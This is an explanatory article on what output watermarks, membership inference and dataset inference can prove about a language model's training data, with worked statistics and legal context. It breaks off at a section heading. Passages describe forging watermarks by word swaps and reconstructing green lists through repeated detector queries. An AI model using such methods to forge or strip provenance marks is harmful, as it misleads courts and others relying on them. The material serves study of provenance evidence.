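# What output watermarks, membership inference and dataset inference can prove about training data

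## The five questions an auditor may be asking

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by predicting it one small piece at a time. Its developer builds it from an enormous body of existing text, called the training data, and the developers of the leading models seldom disclose in detail what that data contains. In lawsuits such as Getty Images v. Stability AI and New York Times v. OpenAI, owners of pictures and articles allege that a company trained a model on their work without permission. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) cite these cases in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*, and use the term training-data proof for evidence meant to convince a third party, such as a judge, that a model was trained on given data.

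Three statistical techniques come up in these disputes. An output watermark is a pattern that a developer plants in a model's word choices. Anyone who holds the watermark key, a secret number, can later test a text for the pattern. Membership inference tests whether a particular document was in a model's training data. Dataset inference combines weak evidence from many documents to test whether a whole collection was in the training data. A watermark is evidence about where a text came from, while the two inference tests concern what went into a model. These are easy to confuse, partly because a model trained on watermarked text can pick up a trace of the watermark. An auditor may be asking any of at least five distinct questions, and evidence that settles one may be useless for another.

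### How a model takes in text

A language model reads and predicts tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. Given the tokens so far, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Software picks one of the likelier tokens, often with some randomness, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

Training sets those probabilities. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3* (2025) illustrates this with a sentence from Jane Austen that begins "There are few people in England". After "There are few", the training procedure compares the model's prediction with the actual next word, "people". It then slightly adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its predictions, to make "people" more likely there. It does the same for every later token in the passage and for the rest of the data.

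The measure of error in all this is the training loss. For a text of $n$ tokens $x_1, \dots, x_n$ it is usually

$$L = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \ln p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}),$$

that is, the average of the negative logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave to the tokens that really came next. A token with probability 0.5 adds 0.69 to the sum and a token with probability 0.01 adds 4.6, so surprising text has a high loss. Since training pushes the loss down on the training data, an unusually low loss on some document is the raw clue behind most membership tests. It is no more than a clue. A nursery rhyme or a standard legal notice will have a low loss in almost any model, whatever became of one particular copy.

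An accusation about training is incomplete unless it specifies the stage of training and the company that did the training. Developers commonly divide training into pretraining, in which the model learns to predict a large and mixed body of text, and fine-tuning, in which they train it further on a smaller, more selective set, for instance to make it follow instructions. The Copyright Office warns that these labels can mislead. Apple changed its data mixture over several stages, starting with bulk web text and moving to better and licensed material. After Meta released the weights of its Llama 3 models, Perplexity and Nvidia trained them further to make their own models.

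Many products fetch documents from a search engine while answering and add the text to the model's input, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. An auditor who sees yesterday's article reproduced in a chatbot's answer may therefore be looking at a document that was never used to train the model.

### What the auditor can see

Which tests are possible depends on which of four levels of access the tester has. With generated text only, the tester sends prompts and reads the replies. With log-probability access, the tester also sees the log-probability the model assigns to each token of a given text, where 0 means certainty and more negative numbers mean lower probability. With the weights, the tester can run the model and examine its internals without restriction. With training records, the tester has the training data and the code, logs and documentation of how the developer used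 it. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, call these black-box, grey-box, white-box and outside-the-box access respectively, though their grey-box category also includes other partial views of a model's workings.

Text outputs, log-probabilities and weights give an auditor progressively more information. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) explains that anyone with the weights can compute the log-probabilities, which are more useful than text alone. Training records fall outside this ranking. Weights contain no list of the documents the model was trained on, and the same data can produce many different models, so a tester with only the records cannot tell how the finished model behaves.

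Outsiders mostly have the lower levels of access. *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's user forum, quotes a GPT-5 series error message that log-probabilities "are not supported with reasoning models". *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, a thread on Google's forum, reports the same restriction for preview versions of Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro. Kirchenbauer, Bartoldson and colleagues (2026) note in *Watermarking for Proprietary Dataset Protection* that a tester could in theory partly work around this by submitting a document repeatedly, one token longer each time, to check the model's next-token predictions. They doubt that this is practical with the interfaces of frontier models.

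Higher levels of access depend on the developer's goodwill. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) found that outside evaluators had not yet piloted white-box access on closed models, and it proposes access to substantial information about the training data as an experimental arrangement. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), evaluators rarely if ever receive the training data.

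### Reading a test result

Most of the tests in this field are hypothesis tests. The tester states a null hypothesis, which is the claim to reject, and asks how surprising the evidence would be if that claim were true. *Reference Guide on Statistics and Research Methods* (Kaye and Stern, 2025), a chapter written for American judges, uses the trial of Dr. Benjamin Spock as an example. The jury came from a panel of 350 people, of whom only 102 were women. The null hypothesis is that the clerk drew the panel at random from a population that was half female. If that were true, the expected number of women would be about 175, and the probability of a gap at least as large as the observed one, called the p-value, would be practically zero.

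The Spock calculation is easy because the behavior of random draws is well understood. A tester can't know in advance how a language model will behave when a certain archive is missing from its training data, and has to find out by comparing models. Suppose a laboratory trains ten small models, five with a newspaper's archive and five without it, and scores each one on a test. The models with the archive score 9, 8, 6, 5 and 3, and the models without it score 7, 4, 2, 1 and 0.

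If the tester accuses every model that scores 5 or more, she catches four of the five that had the archive, a true positive rate of 80%, and wrongly accuses one of the five that did not, a false positive rate of 20%. Raising the bar to 8 removes the false accusation but cuts the true positive rate to 40%. (Five clean results would not show that the false positive rate is zero, either. With a real rate of 45%, five models in a row would still escape accusation about one time in twenty.)

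Researchers often report a single figure, the AUC, which does not depend on where the bar is. It is the chance that a random item from the first group scores higher than a random item from the second. Here the models with the archive score higher in 21 of the 25 possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.84, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Membership inference usually scores documents, comparing members and non-members of one model's training data, but the arithmetic is the same. The AUC lets researchers avoid choosing a bar, as Kirchenbauer and colleagues point out, but anyone who makes an actual accusation has to choose one.

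An eleventh model, whose history is unknown, scores 8, higher than any of the five models without the archive. If it also lacked the archive and was otherwise like them, it would be equally likely to rank anywhere from first to sixth, so the p-value for ranking first is one in six, or about 0.17. With only five models for comparison, no score could produce a lower p-value. A p-value of 0.01 would require at least 99, which is infeasible for a frontier model. Zhang and colleagues regard the lack of these comparison models as the central obstacle to a training-data proof.

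Kaye and Stern also warn against reading the p-value as the probability that the null hypothesis is true. The two can differ greatly. If 10 of 1,000 models had the archive, a test with a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 5% would flag 8 models correctly and about 50 wrongly, so most of the accusations would be false even though each rested on a "significant" result. Repeated testing can also mislead. Ten heads in the first ten tosses of a coin is strong evidence of bias, but a run of ten heads somewhere in a few thousand tosses is to be expected. A publisher who tries many models or many versions of a test and reports the best result is in the second situation. A negative result proves little if the test has a low true positive rate.

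### The questions and their tests

*Did this model write this text?* The tester looks for an output watermark, which requires the text and the watermark key. A positive result means the model probably helped write the text. A negative result may only mean that the watermark was switched off or that editing removed it.

*Did this model learn from another model's outputs?* Training one model on the outputs of another is called distillation. If those outputs carried a watermark, the new model's predictions may lean slightly towards the same pattern, an effect that papers call "radioactivity". *Leave No TRACE* (2025) describes it as an unintended side effect, since watermarks were designed to tell machine-written text from human writing. The tester needs the first model's watermark key and some access to the second model to look for it.

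*Was this document in the training data?* Membership inference tries to answer this, usually from the model's loss on the document. Kirchenbauer and colleagues observe that the unit is arbitrary at the scale of pretraining, where a "sample" could be a document, a sentence or a word, and that samples share many phrases. An auditor would have to decide beforehand whether a syndicated copy or a long quotation on a blog counts. The auditor also needs documents known not to be in the training data for comparison and, for the more demanding methods, has to train reference models with or without the suspected data.

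*Did the developer use this collection?* Dataset inference addresses this question, which Kirchenbauer and colleagues consider the more relevant one for intellectual property disputes. The auditor usually compares the collection with a held-out set of documents of the same kind that are known not to have been used in training.

An owner who plans ahead can also use a data watermark, which is any random mark added to documents before their release, to test later whether a model was trained on a document or collection. One kind is a canary, a random string placed in a document so that its trace in a model can be tested. In a version that Kirchenbauer and colleagues study, the owner has a language model paraphrase the documents under a secret watermark key and later tests the suspect model for that key. The same method detects distillation, but here the owner of the documents holds the key,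 so the result is evidence about the owner's collection. *Dataset Ownership in the Era of Large Language Models* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) classifies methods across the field by how much they alter the data, and finds that most of the work so far concerns images. For an auditor, the main difference between methods is timing, because nobody can mark an archive after the developer has copied it.

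*Is the developer's account of the whole training set true and complete?* An auditor cannot answer this from scores on documents or collections. A convincing positive result can refute a developer's denial that it used a certain archive, but negative results, however many, cover only the collections that somebody thought to test. The auditor needs the training records and a way to tie them to the model that the developer released.

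| Question | Test | Evidence needed | Who can run it | Marked beforehand? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did this model write this text? | Output watermark detection | The text and the watermark key | The key holder, usually the developer | Yes, as the model writes |
| Did this model learn from another model's outputs? | Test for an inherited watermark signal | The other model's key; the suspect model's predictions or generated text | The key holder, with access to the suspect model | Yes, in the other model's outputs |
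| Was this document in the training data? | Membership inference | Usually the loss on the document; non-members or reference models for comparison | Anyone with the document, the comparisons and log-probability access | No, except for a canary |
| Did the developer use this collection? | Dataset inference | Scores on many of its documents and on a held-out set | Most easily the owner, who may have unpublished documents to hold out | No, except for a data watermark |
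| Is the developer's account true and complete? | Audit of disclosures and training records | Data, code and logs, tied to the released model | An auditor with the developer's cooperation or legal powers | No |

### A watermark in a rival's article

Suppose a publisher suspects a competitor of copying its reporting. It persuades the developer of a popular model to check one of the competitor's articles, and the developer finds the model's watermark throughout, with a p-value of one in a million. The publisher's lawyers now want to argue that the developer trained the model on the publisher's archive.

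The watermark result doesn't help the publisher show that the model was trained on its archive. The test rejects the null hypothesis that somebody wrote the article without the watermark key, which gives the publisher good evidence that the model was involved in writing it. But the test doesn't use the archive, and a model trained on none of it would leave the same watermark.

A close match between the article and one of the publisher's own stories adds little evidence that the model was trained on that story. The competitor may have pasted the story into a prompt and asked for a new version, or the product may have fetched it from the web. Kirchenbauer and colleagues cite research showing that a text's presence in the training data is often neither necessary nor sufficient for a model to produce a given output.

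A court faced a similar gap in a case that Kaye and Stern recount. A casino won 6% at its craps tables, where it should have won about 20%, and blamed its employees in an insurance claim. The figures proved that something was wrong at the tables but not who was responsible, since other forms of cheating could explain them equally well, and the court was not persuaded. The publisher has a weaker case than the casino, because the publisher's figures do not even show that anything went wrong in training.

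To learn whether the model was trained on its archive, the publisher has to test the model. It could compare the model's loss on archived stories with the loss on similar stories that the developer cannot have had. If the publisher had marked the archive with its own key before publication, it could also test for that mark. The watermark in the competitor's article may still provide evidence about training to the developer who holds its key. If another company trains a model on enough of the competitor's watermarked articles, that model may inherit the signal, and the developer can test for it.

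## Checking whether a text carries an output watermark

The developer could check the competitor's article without running a language model, using only the text, the watermark key and some arithmetic. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) proposed a scheme, known as the green list, that is simple enough to work through by hand.

### Counting green tokens

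Before the model picks each token, the software combines the secret key with the token or tokens just before it and runs the result through a hash function, whose output looks random but is always the same for the same input. The software uses that output to divide the vocabulary into a green list, which holds a fixed share $g$ of all tokens, and a red list, which holds the rest. It then adds a constant, $\delta$, to the model's raw score for every green token, and the model picks the next token in the usual way.

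With $\delta = 2$, the odds of a green token against a red one rise by a factor of $e^2$, or about 7.4. Suppose "overcast" and "grey" are the only words the model might write after "The weather today was cold and", and they are equally likely. If "overcast" is green and "grey" is red, the probability of "overcast" rises from 50% to 88%. The effect is smaller when the model strongly prefers one word. A red word with a probability of 99% would still come up at least 93% of the time. A cruder version bans red tokens altogether, which would sometimes stop a model from writing "Obama" after "Barack".

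To test a text, the key holder splits it into tokens, works out the green list again at each position and counts the green tokens. Somebody who writes without the key will land on green tokens at about the rate $g$, by luck. For a text of $T$ tokens, of which $G$ are green, the test statistic is

$$z = \frac{G - gT}{\sqrt{g(1-g)T}}.$$

The top line is the surplus of green tokens over what luck would give, and the bottom line is the standard deviation, the typical size of the chance variation in that count. Take a passage of 200 tokens and a green share of 0.25. Luck would give about 50 green tokens, with a standard deviation of 6.1. If the tester counts 80, then $z = 30/6.1 = 4.9$, and the normal curve gives a p-value of about 5 in 10 million. (The normal curve is an approximation, and here it flatters the accuser a little. Adding up the exact binomial probabilities gives about 2 in a million,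 which is the figure an expert witness ought to use.)

The formula assumes that each token's chance of being green is independent of the others, and repeated phrases break that assumption. If "Obama" happens to be green after "Barack", a human-written profile that repeats the full name thirty times will have thirty green tokens because of one coincidence. Kirchenbauer and colleagues therefore recommend counting each repeated sequence only once.

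This p-value is better justified than the one for the newspaper archive, which relied on a few comparison models. A watermark key is a random number, so probability theory describes how unmarked text should score. Anyone who doubts the theory can easily check it by scoring the same text under a thousand random keys that nobody has used.

In one experiment, Kirchenbauer and colleagues generated about 500 passages of roughly 200 tokens with OPT-1.3B, a small open model. With $g = 0.25$, $\delta = 2$ and a detection threshold of $z = 4$, they detected 99.4% of the passages, but with $\delta = 1$ they detected 72.9%. They wrongly flagged none of the human-written passages in either run. In theory, the false positive rate at that threshold is 3 in 100,000, and 500 passages are far too few to confirm such a low rate.

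The chance of a false positive also grows with the number of tests. A university that screens two million essays and accuses a student whenever the p-value is below 5 in 10 million should expect about one false accusation. A developer that tries ten keys on every text has to multiply its p-values by about ten to account for the extra tests.

### Changing only the source of randomness

The green list alters the model's probabilities, and a larger $\delta$ makes the watermark easier to detect but lowers the text's quality somewhat. Other schemes leave the probabilities unchanged and use the key only to determine the random draw. In 2022, while working at OpenAI, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson described such a scheme in *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism*. His software replaces the ordinary random numbers with the output of a keyed function, which looks random to anyone without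 the key.

*Improving Detection of Watermarked Language Models* (Bahri and Wieting, 2025) gives the rule for choosing each token. For each candidate token $i$, with probability $p_i$ under the model, the software hashes the key, the last few tokens and the candidate to get a number $u_i$ between 0 and 1. It then chooses the token with the largest value of $u_i^{1/p_i}$. Suppose "overcast" has a probability of 0.6 and its $u_i$ is 0.5, while "grey" has a probability of 0.4 and its $u_i$ is 0.7. The formula gives 0.31 for "overcast" and 0.41 for "grey", so the software chooses "grey".

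The exponent penalizes the less likely word just enough that, over all the numbers the two words could draw, "overcast" wins 60% of the time and "grey" 40%. This happens because $-\ln(u_i)/p_i$ behaves like the random waiting time for an event that happens at rate $p_i$. The token with the shortest wait wins, and each token's chance of being first is its share of the total rate, which is $p_i$.

Winning tokens tend to have a high $u$, so the tester adds up $-\ln(1-u)$ over the text and checks whether the total is unusually high. In text written without the key, each token contributes 1 on average, so 200 tokens total about 200, with a standard deviation of 14. If the model had two equally likely candidates at every step, the average contribution is 1.5 and the total is about 300, seven standard deviations higher. If it had only one possible candidate at every step, the average is 1 and the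 text carries no signal.

Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text chooses each token through a knockout tournament. *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the method with three rounds. The software draws eight candidates from the model's probabilities, with repeats allowed, and pairs them. A hash of the key and the last four tokens determines three scoring functions, each of which gives every token in the vocabulary a 0 or a 1. In each pair, the candidate with the higher score under the first function advances, with ties broken at random. The second and third functions decide the next two rounds in the same way, and the final winner becomes the next token. Most of the paper's experiments used 30 rounds. The tester averages the scores of a text's tokens over all the rounds, and an average well above 0.5 indicates the watermark.

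The tournament preserves quality because, before the scores are known, the winner of a match has the same distribution as one ordinary draw from the model. Both candidates come from the model's own probabilities, and the key assigns zeros and ones without regard to meaning, so either candidate is equally likely to win. The same argument applies to the next round.

This guarantee holds on average over all possible keys. Han and Hashimoto (2026) point out in *Reconciling Privacy with Provenance for Language Model Watermarks* that any single key biases which words follow a given phrase. Detection depends on this bias. If the same four tokens keep recurring, the same bias recurs too, and the model can get stuck in a loop. Dathathri and colleagues therefore switch the watermark off at contexts that have already appeared in the response. They still found slightly less variety between separate responses.

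They also tested whether the watermark affected quality for Gemini's users. Over about 20 million responses, with and without the watermark, the thumbs-up rate differed by 0.01% and the thumbs-down rate by 0.02%, both well within chance. Few users rate answers, so this is a crude measure, but human raters who compared answers to 3,000 questions side by side found no significant difference either.

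### Who marks text and who can check it

In 2026 European law made text watermarks common in commercial products. Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires providers of generative AI systems to mark their output in a machine-readable format. According to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026), the duty applied from 2 August 2026 to systems launched on or after that date, while older systems had until 2 December. Companies can use the European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* to show that they comply. About 190 organizations had signed it by the end of July, and the European Commission (2026) lists Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among them. In September the list did not include xAI, Amazon or Apple, but the legal duty applies whether or not a company signs.

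Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026), published on August 14, describes a version of SynthID-Text that changes only the source of randomness. Anthropic applies the watermark worldwide because the company has no durable way to limit it by region, and the law firm Barnes & Thornburg notes that customers cannot turn it off. OpenAI chose a narrower rollout in October for its own system, textGrain. Abu-Fadel (2026), in *OpenAI starts text watermarking in ChatGPT and Codex for EU users*, reports that textGrain covers eligible ChatGPT and Codex users in the EU. Businesses that use OpenAI's API can opt in anywhere in the world.

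Each developer holds its own key, and Anthropic's key cannot be used to identify text from ChatGPT or Gemini, so an auditor with an article of unknown origin has to approach each company separately.

The general public still has no detector for Claude's text, as Stellman (2026) reported on November 20 in *Claude Watermarks Your Words, and You Can't Check Them (Yet)*. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* describes a private preview for eligible organizations such as regulators, police, news media and independent researchers, and for businesses that must check their own Claude output. OpenAI is also starting with researchers, according to its *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* (2026). The Code generally asks for a free detection tool, but the law firm PLMJ explains that the Code reserves watermark detection in free-form text for specialists and treats it as less reliable.

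Security is another reason to restrict access to the detector. Kirchenbauer and colleagues show that an outsider with unlimited use of it could reconstruct the green lists by brute force. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a complete reconstruction would take about 2.5 billion tokens of queries if the lists depend on one preceding token, and 125 trillion if they depend on two. A partial reconstruction would take fewer.

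When a detector is closed, outsiders have to rely on the error rates its developer reports. No widely accepted benchmark exists yet, and Tech Policy Press expects providers to rely at first on internal tests. A judge given a positive result should ask for the false positive rate on texts like the one in dispute, and how many keys and passages the developer tried.

### What a positive result shows

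A strong positive result means that the model probably chose many of the words in the passage, but it can't show that the model was the only author. Anthropic states that the test cannot distinguish text Claude wrote from text it heavily edited. A translation by Claude carries the watermark throughout because Claude chose every word, even if a human supplied every idea.

Whether proofread text carries a detectable watermark depends on how much Claude rewrote. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* warns that a press office could add an AI watermark to its own release merely by having Claude clean it up. Anthropic replies, in effect, that a handful of corrections may be too few to detect. It also states that neither the watermark pattern nor the key contains any information about the user, the organization or the chat.

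As the publisher's case showed, a watermark is no evidence about training data either. Auditors might most hope to find a watermark in passages that a model copies word for word from its training data, but those passages may carry no detectable one. In one of Kirchenbauer and colleagues' examples, the model continued a local sports report in nearly the same words as the original, and the text scored $z = -1.13$. They attribute such failures to memorization, which makes the model give each next word such a high probability that the bonus for green tokens makes no difference.

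### Why a negative result shows little

Rijo (2026) reports in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* that OpenAI's test catches about 80% of watermarked 200-token passages at a false positive target of 1%. If half the passages in a collection are unedited ChatGPT text with the watermark on and people wrote the rest, about one in six of the passages in which the test finds no watermark would still come from ChatGPT. This case favors the test, because in practice the text may come from an older model, a business that never opted in or a developer that uses no watermark, and somebody may have edited it. Anthropic also warns that Claude Sonnet 4.6 may not mark text reliably if a customer changes its randomness settings.

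Short texts give weak evidence of a watermark because $z$ grows only with the square root of the length. If 40% of the tokens are green, as in the worked example, cutting the passage from 200 tokens to 50 lowers $z$ from 4.9 to 2.4. The p-value is then 0.007, so about one in 140 human-written passages would score at least as high.

How easily a watermark can be detected depends as much on the text's subject as on its length. A watermark can only influence word choice where more than one word would fit. Researchers measure this freedom as entropy, which is high when many tokens are about equally likely and zero when the next one is certain. Anthropic gives the example of a sentence about Isaac Newton's most famous work that has reached "Principia". Only "Mathematica" can follow, so the watermark can't affect the choice. Computer code consists largely of such forced choices, although comments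 in the code allow more freedom.

Bahri and Wieting found that watermark detection was right only 75% of the time on the fifth of their test prompts with the least entropy. Adding a classifier trained to recognize machine-written text raised accuracy above 95%. This combined test is more useful to a developer but harder to defend in court, because the classifier's false positive rate depends on the kind of writing it is tested on. Low entropy may become a bigger problem as models improve. Dathathri and colleagues note that larger or more advanced models tend to be more certain of the next token, and that training a model on human ratings can reduce its entropy further.

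### Forged watermarks

A positive result on the green-list test is evidence that the text came from the model or from someone else who has learned the rule that divides the vocabulary. Han and Hashimoto make the guarantee on false positives conditional on the key staying secret, and Dathathri and colleagues list forgery, which they call spoofing, among the known weaknesses of SynthID-Text and similar schemes.

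A forger could obtain the key from an insider or infer part of the rule from a large sample of marked text. But the easiest method requires no knowledge of the rule. The forger asks the model for a harmless account of a business deal and then replaces "paid" with "bribed". If each green list depends only on the token before it, swapping one token affects at most two positions. The count in the worked example would fall by at most 2, from 80 to 78, and $z$ from 4.9 to 4.6. The test would still correctly detect the model's involvement, even though the forger supplied the word that matters in a libel case.

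The developer could forge its own watermark perfectly, since the same key creates the watermark and checks for it. This is a serious problem mainly when the developer is a party to the dispute, for instance when it accuses a rival of training on its outputs and offers a trace of its watermark as proof.

A court could ask the developer to prove that it fixed the key before the dispute began, and could have a neutral expert run the test. It could also ask for server records, since a stored copy of the output would show whether the model wrote "paid" or "bribed". Aaronson considered a database of everything the model had written as an alternative to watermarks. He worried about users' privacy, but thought that serious cases involving law enforcement might require such a database.

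## Why a training claim needs a known false positive rate

A watermark test has a known false positive rate because its key is a random number. Nobody picked a newspaper's archive at random, so a newspaper that accuses a developer of training on its archive has to estimate the rate some other way. Zhang and colleagues argue that membership inference gives an outsider no sound way to estimate the rate for ordinary documents and a large commercial model.

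### The missing comparison

A low loss on an article means little until the accuser knows what loss to expect from the same kind of model trained without it. The null hypothesis must specify what else was in the training data, including any near copies, so "the article was not in the training data" is too vague. Zhang and colleagues therefore imagine that the developer has collected a dataset $D$ that includes the article, $x$, and then flips a coin. On heads, the developer trains the model on all of $D$. On tails, the developer deletes $x$ and trains on the remainder, $D_0$. The null hypothesis is that the coin landed tails. In practice, the article might be left out because of a crawler error or a copyright filter.

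The false positive rate is then

$$\text{FPR} = \Pr_{f \sim \text{Train}(D_0)}\left[\,T(f, x) \in S\,\right],$$

where $f$ is one of the models that training on $D_0$ could produce, $T$ is the test score, such as the loss, and $S$ is the range of scores that leads to an accusation. The article stays fixed while the model varies. To estimate the rate, the accuser would train many models on $D_0$ and count how many of them fail the test.

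An outsider knows neither $D_0$ nor the training procedure, and even someone who knew both would have to pay for a series of enormous training runs. Researchers who train small models on data they control don't have these problems, and Zhang and colleagues accept membership tests for that kind of work, such as checking whether a privacy defense leaks.

### Three substitutes

Most accusers have only one model, so they estimate the false positive rate by testing that model on other documents. A newspaper might take 1,000 articles from after the training cutoff, the date at which the developer stopped collecting data. If 10 of them have a loss below a chosen threshold, the newspaper reports a false positive rate of 1%. But the newer articles mention people and events that are missing from the training data, and their topics and style may also differ from those of older articles. The model may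 well have a lower loss on the older articles, whether or not the developer used them.

Better-matched articles would not fully solve the problem, as Zhang and colleagues show with an example they call the "bad" model. Suppose that half of all models trained without $x$ have a loss of 0 on it and the other half have a loss of 1, while all of them have a loss of 1 on every other unused document. If the tester accuses the developer whenever the loss on $x$ is below 0.5, the true false positive rate is 50%. But a tester who estimates that rate from other unused documents will report zero, however many documents they check, because the loss on $x$ varies between training runs and the tester has only one run.

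Another approach is to compare documents from just before and just after the cutoff. Meeus and colleagues, whose work Zhang and colleagues discuss, did this with arXiv papers from the months on either side of the cutoff of OpenLLaMA, an open model, and simple classifiers could not tell the two groups apart. This removes much of the difference in content, but it restricts the test to documents from one month. A cutoff is the date of the newest data of any kind, so a developer that last copied arXiv a year earlier would pass the test despite having used all the older papers. Recent documents have also had less time to spread across the web, and a model is more likely to memorize text that appears many times. The cutoff itself is unreliable too, since OpenAI has acknowledged that its training data may include some material from after the official date.

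Maini and colleagues, who developed dataset inference, suggested that an author could compare a published text with drafts that never left her computer. Drafts share the subject and period of the final version, but they are usually less polished, which could raise their loss in any model. Zhang and colleagues object, more seriously, that publishing a text changes the rest of the web.

In one hypothetical example, J.K. Rowling drew her hero's name at random from a list, so "Leo Osborne" was as likely as "Harry Potter". A developer later collects web data, removes every excerpt of the books and trains a model on the rest. The tester compares the model's loss on the real text with its loss on the same text with the names changed. The real text will very likely have the lower loss, because the remaining data is full of encyclopedia entries, reviews and fan sites about Harry Potter. The test would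 then produce a false positive, even though the developer had taken care not to use the books. A fair comparison would need a second model, trained on a web where everyone had written about Leo Osborne instead. The problem would be smaller for an obscure article that nobody quoted, but people are more likely to sue over well-known work.

### A random draw made in advance

The Harry Potter test fails even if the name was chosen at random, because the choice influenced the rest of the training data. Zhang and colleagues show that the false positive rate has a simple upper limit if the choice is random and does not influence the rest of the training data.

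Suppose a publisher draws a string $x$ uniformly at random from a set $\mathcal{X}$ and hides it in an article, where nobody is likely to read or repeat it. The tester later computes the model's loss on every string in the set, ranks them from the lowest loss upwards and makes an accusation if $x$ is among the first $k$. If the developer did not train on $x$, and the model does not depend in any other way on which string the publisher drew, then

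$$\Pr\left[\text{rank}(x) \le k\right] \le \frac{k}{|\mathcal{X}|}.$$

This is because any one finished model fixes the ranking, and at most $k$ strings can occupy the first $k$ places. The publisher was equally likely to draw any string in the set, so the chance that it drew one of those $k$ is at most $k/|\mathcal{X}|$. This limit holds for every model that training could have produced, so it also holds for the average over all of them.

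With $|\mathcal{X}| = 1{,}000$ and $k = 10$, the false positive rate is at most 10/1,000, or 1%. To lower that bound to one in a thousand, a tester has to set $k = 1$, so that only a first-place rank counts. The "bad" model does not raise the bound. It may have an inexplicably low loss on one of the thousand strings, but that can cause a false positive only if the publisher happened to draw that string.

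In the earlier newspaper archive example, a p-value of 0.01 required 99 comparison models. Here 99 alternative strings are enough, and they take almost no compute to score. If the publisher gives each article a random nine-digit number, there are a billion possibilities, and the tester can rank the real number against a random sample of the others.

Canaries use this result, and data watermarks rely on a random key in a similar way. Zhang and colleagues also accept verbatim extraction as evidence, where the model reproduces a long passage that it could hardly have produced by chance.

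### Whether courts need this much

Courts rarely ask for a measured false positive rate. Testimony from a witness who watched an engineer download the archive doesn't have one, and in an American civil case the claimant usually has to show only that the claim is more likely true than not. Ertan, Böge and colleagues (2026) point out in *On the Evidentiary Limits of Membership Inference for Copyright Auditing* that the court in Bartz v. Anthropic (2025), a case about training on books, relied entirely on documents and the company's admissions and considered no technical analysis of the model.

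They expect later cases to lack such admissions, which would make technical evidence more important. In American federal courts, that evidence must meet the reliability standard in Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals (1993). The known or potential error rate is one of several factors judges consider under Daubert, which sets no maximum rate.

A test with a fairly high false positive rate can still be useful if the court knows the rate. Suppose a judge thinks, from other evidence, that there is a 30% chance that the developer used the archive. A test that detects 40% of such uses then gives a positive result. If the false positive rate is 10%, the probability rises to 63%. If it is 40%, the probability stays at 30%, because a positive result is equally likely whether or not the developer used the archive. A judge who doesn't know which rate applies cannot tell whether the result is evidence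 of use. Zhang and colleagues therefore have a stronger case for requiring a known rate than for requiring a very low one.

A membership test's average false positive rate is a fair guide to a disputed article only if that article is typical. Courts accept average error rates for other tests, such as breath tests, whose error rates are measured on other drivers. But Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Provable Training Data Identification for Large Language Models*, warn that a low average rate can hide a much higher one for some kinds of document. Publishers also don't choose their exhibits at random. They will pick articles with strikingly low losses, and some of those will have been widely quoted online, which could explain the low loss even if the model wasn't trained on the articles themselves.

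### Replies from the defenders

Liu and colleagues largely concede the point about single documents and try to control the errors in a list. Their method compares each suspected document with $n$ known non-members. If $m$ of these have a score at least as suspicious, the document's p-value is $(1+m)/(n+1)$. A standard statistical procedure then selects a list in which, on average, no more than a chosen share of the entries are wrong. With a target of 5%, they measured an error share of 4.9% in one experiment on Pythia-1.4B, an open model. *Membership Inference Attacks with False Discovery Rate Control* (Zhao, Qian and colleagues, 2025) offers a similar guarantee.

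Liu and colleagues' guarantee requires the known non-members to resemble the suspect documents that were not used in training. Their experiment met this condition by randomly splitting one pool of non-members between the two groups. That pool came from a benchmark whose non-members all date from 2023 or later, so the experiment did not test whether the method wrongly flags older unused documents, such as articles in a newspaper's archive. For real cases, Liu and colleagues suggest non-members from after the cutoff or from private files, which have the same problems as the first and third substitutes.

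In *Causal Evaluation of Membership Inference Attacks* (2026), Even, Berenfeld and colleagues try to correct for the mismatch between training documents and the later documents used as non-members. They compare the later documents to untreated patients in an observational medical study, who may differ from the treated patients in many ways. They use a classifier to estimate from the text how likely each document is to be a member, and give more weight to non-members that look like members. In one experiment, they fine-tuned a small model on titles of White House statements from the Biden administration and used titles from the second Trump administration as non-members. Weighting reduced the AUC from above 0.95 to about 0.6, close to the result with Biden titles held out of training.

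This is an improvement for researchers who want to know how well a test works. It helps an accuser less, because the method needs some documents already known to be members, and every kind of member must have comparable non-members. It also estimates only average effects over a population, not the effect of training on one particular document, because that document was either in the data or not and only one of those cases can be observed.

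Maini and others who work on dataset inference have found that it can give a false positive even in a very favorable case. In *Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data* (2025), Zhao, Maini and colleagues shuffled one blogger's posts and split them into three parts. They fine-tuned a model on the first part and tested whether it had been trained on the second, using the third for comparison. It had not, but the test gave p-values of 0.002 or less in all five versions they tried. They attribute this to differences in topic between posts. The random split probably didn't prevent the error because it assigned whole posts, whereas the test scored several passages from each post, and passages from the same post are not independent evidence.

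Their remedy is to have a language model write imitations of the author's text for comparison. One classifier tries to tell real from imitation using the text alone, and another also gets the suspect model's scores. The result counts as evidence of training only if the second classifier does better. This accounts for differences visible in the text, but it might not clear the developer in the Harry Potter example, where the model's scores favor the real text for reasons unrelated to the books themselves.

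### Error rates from similar models

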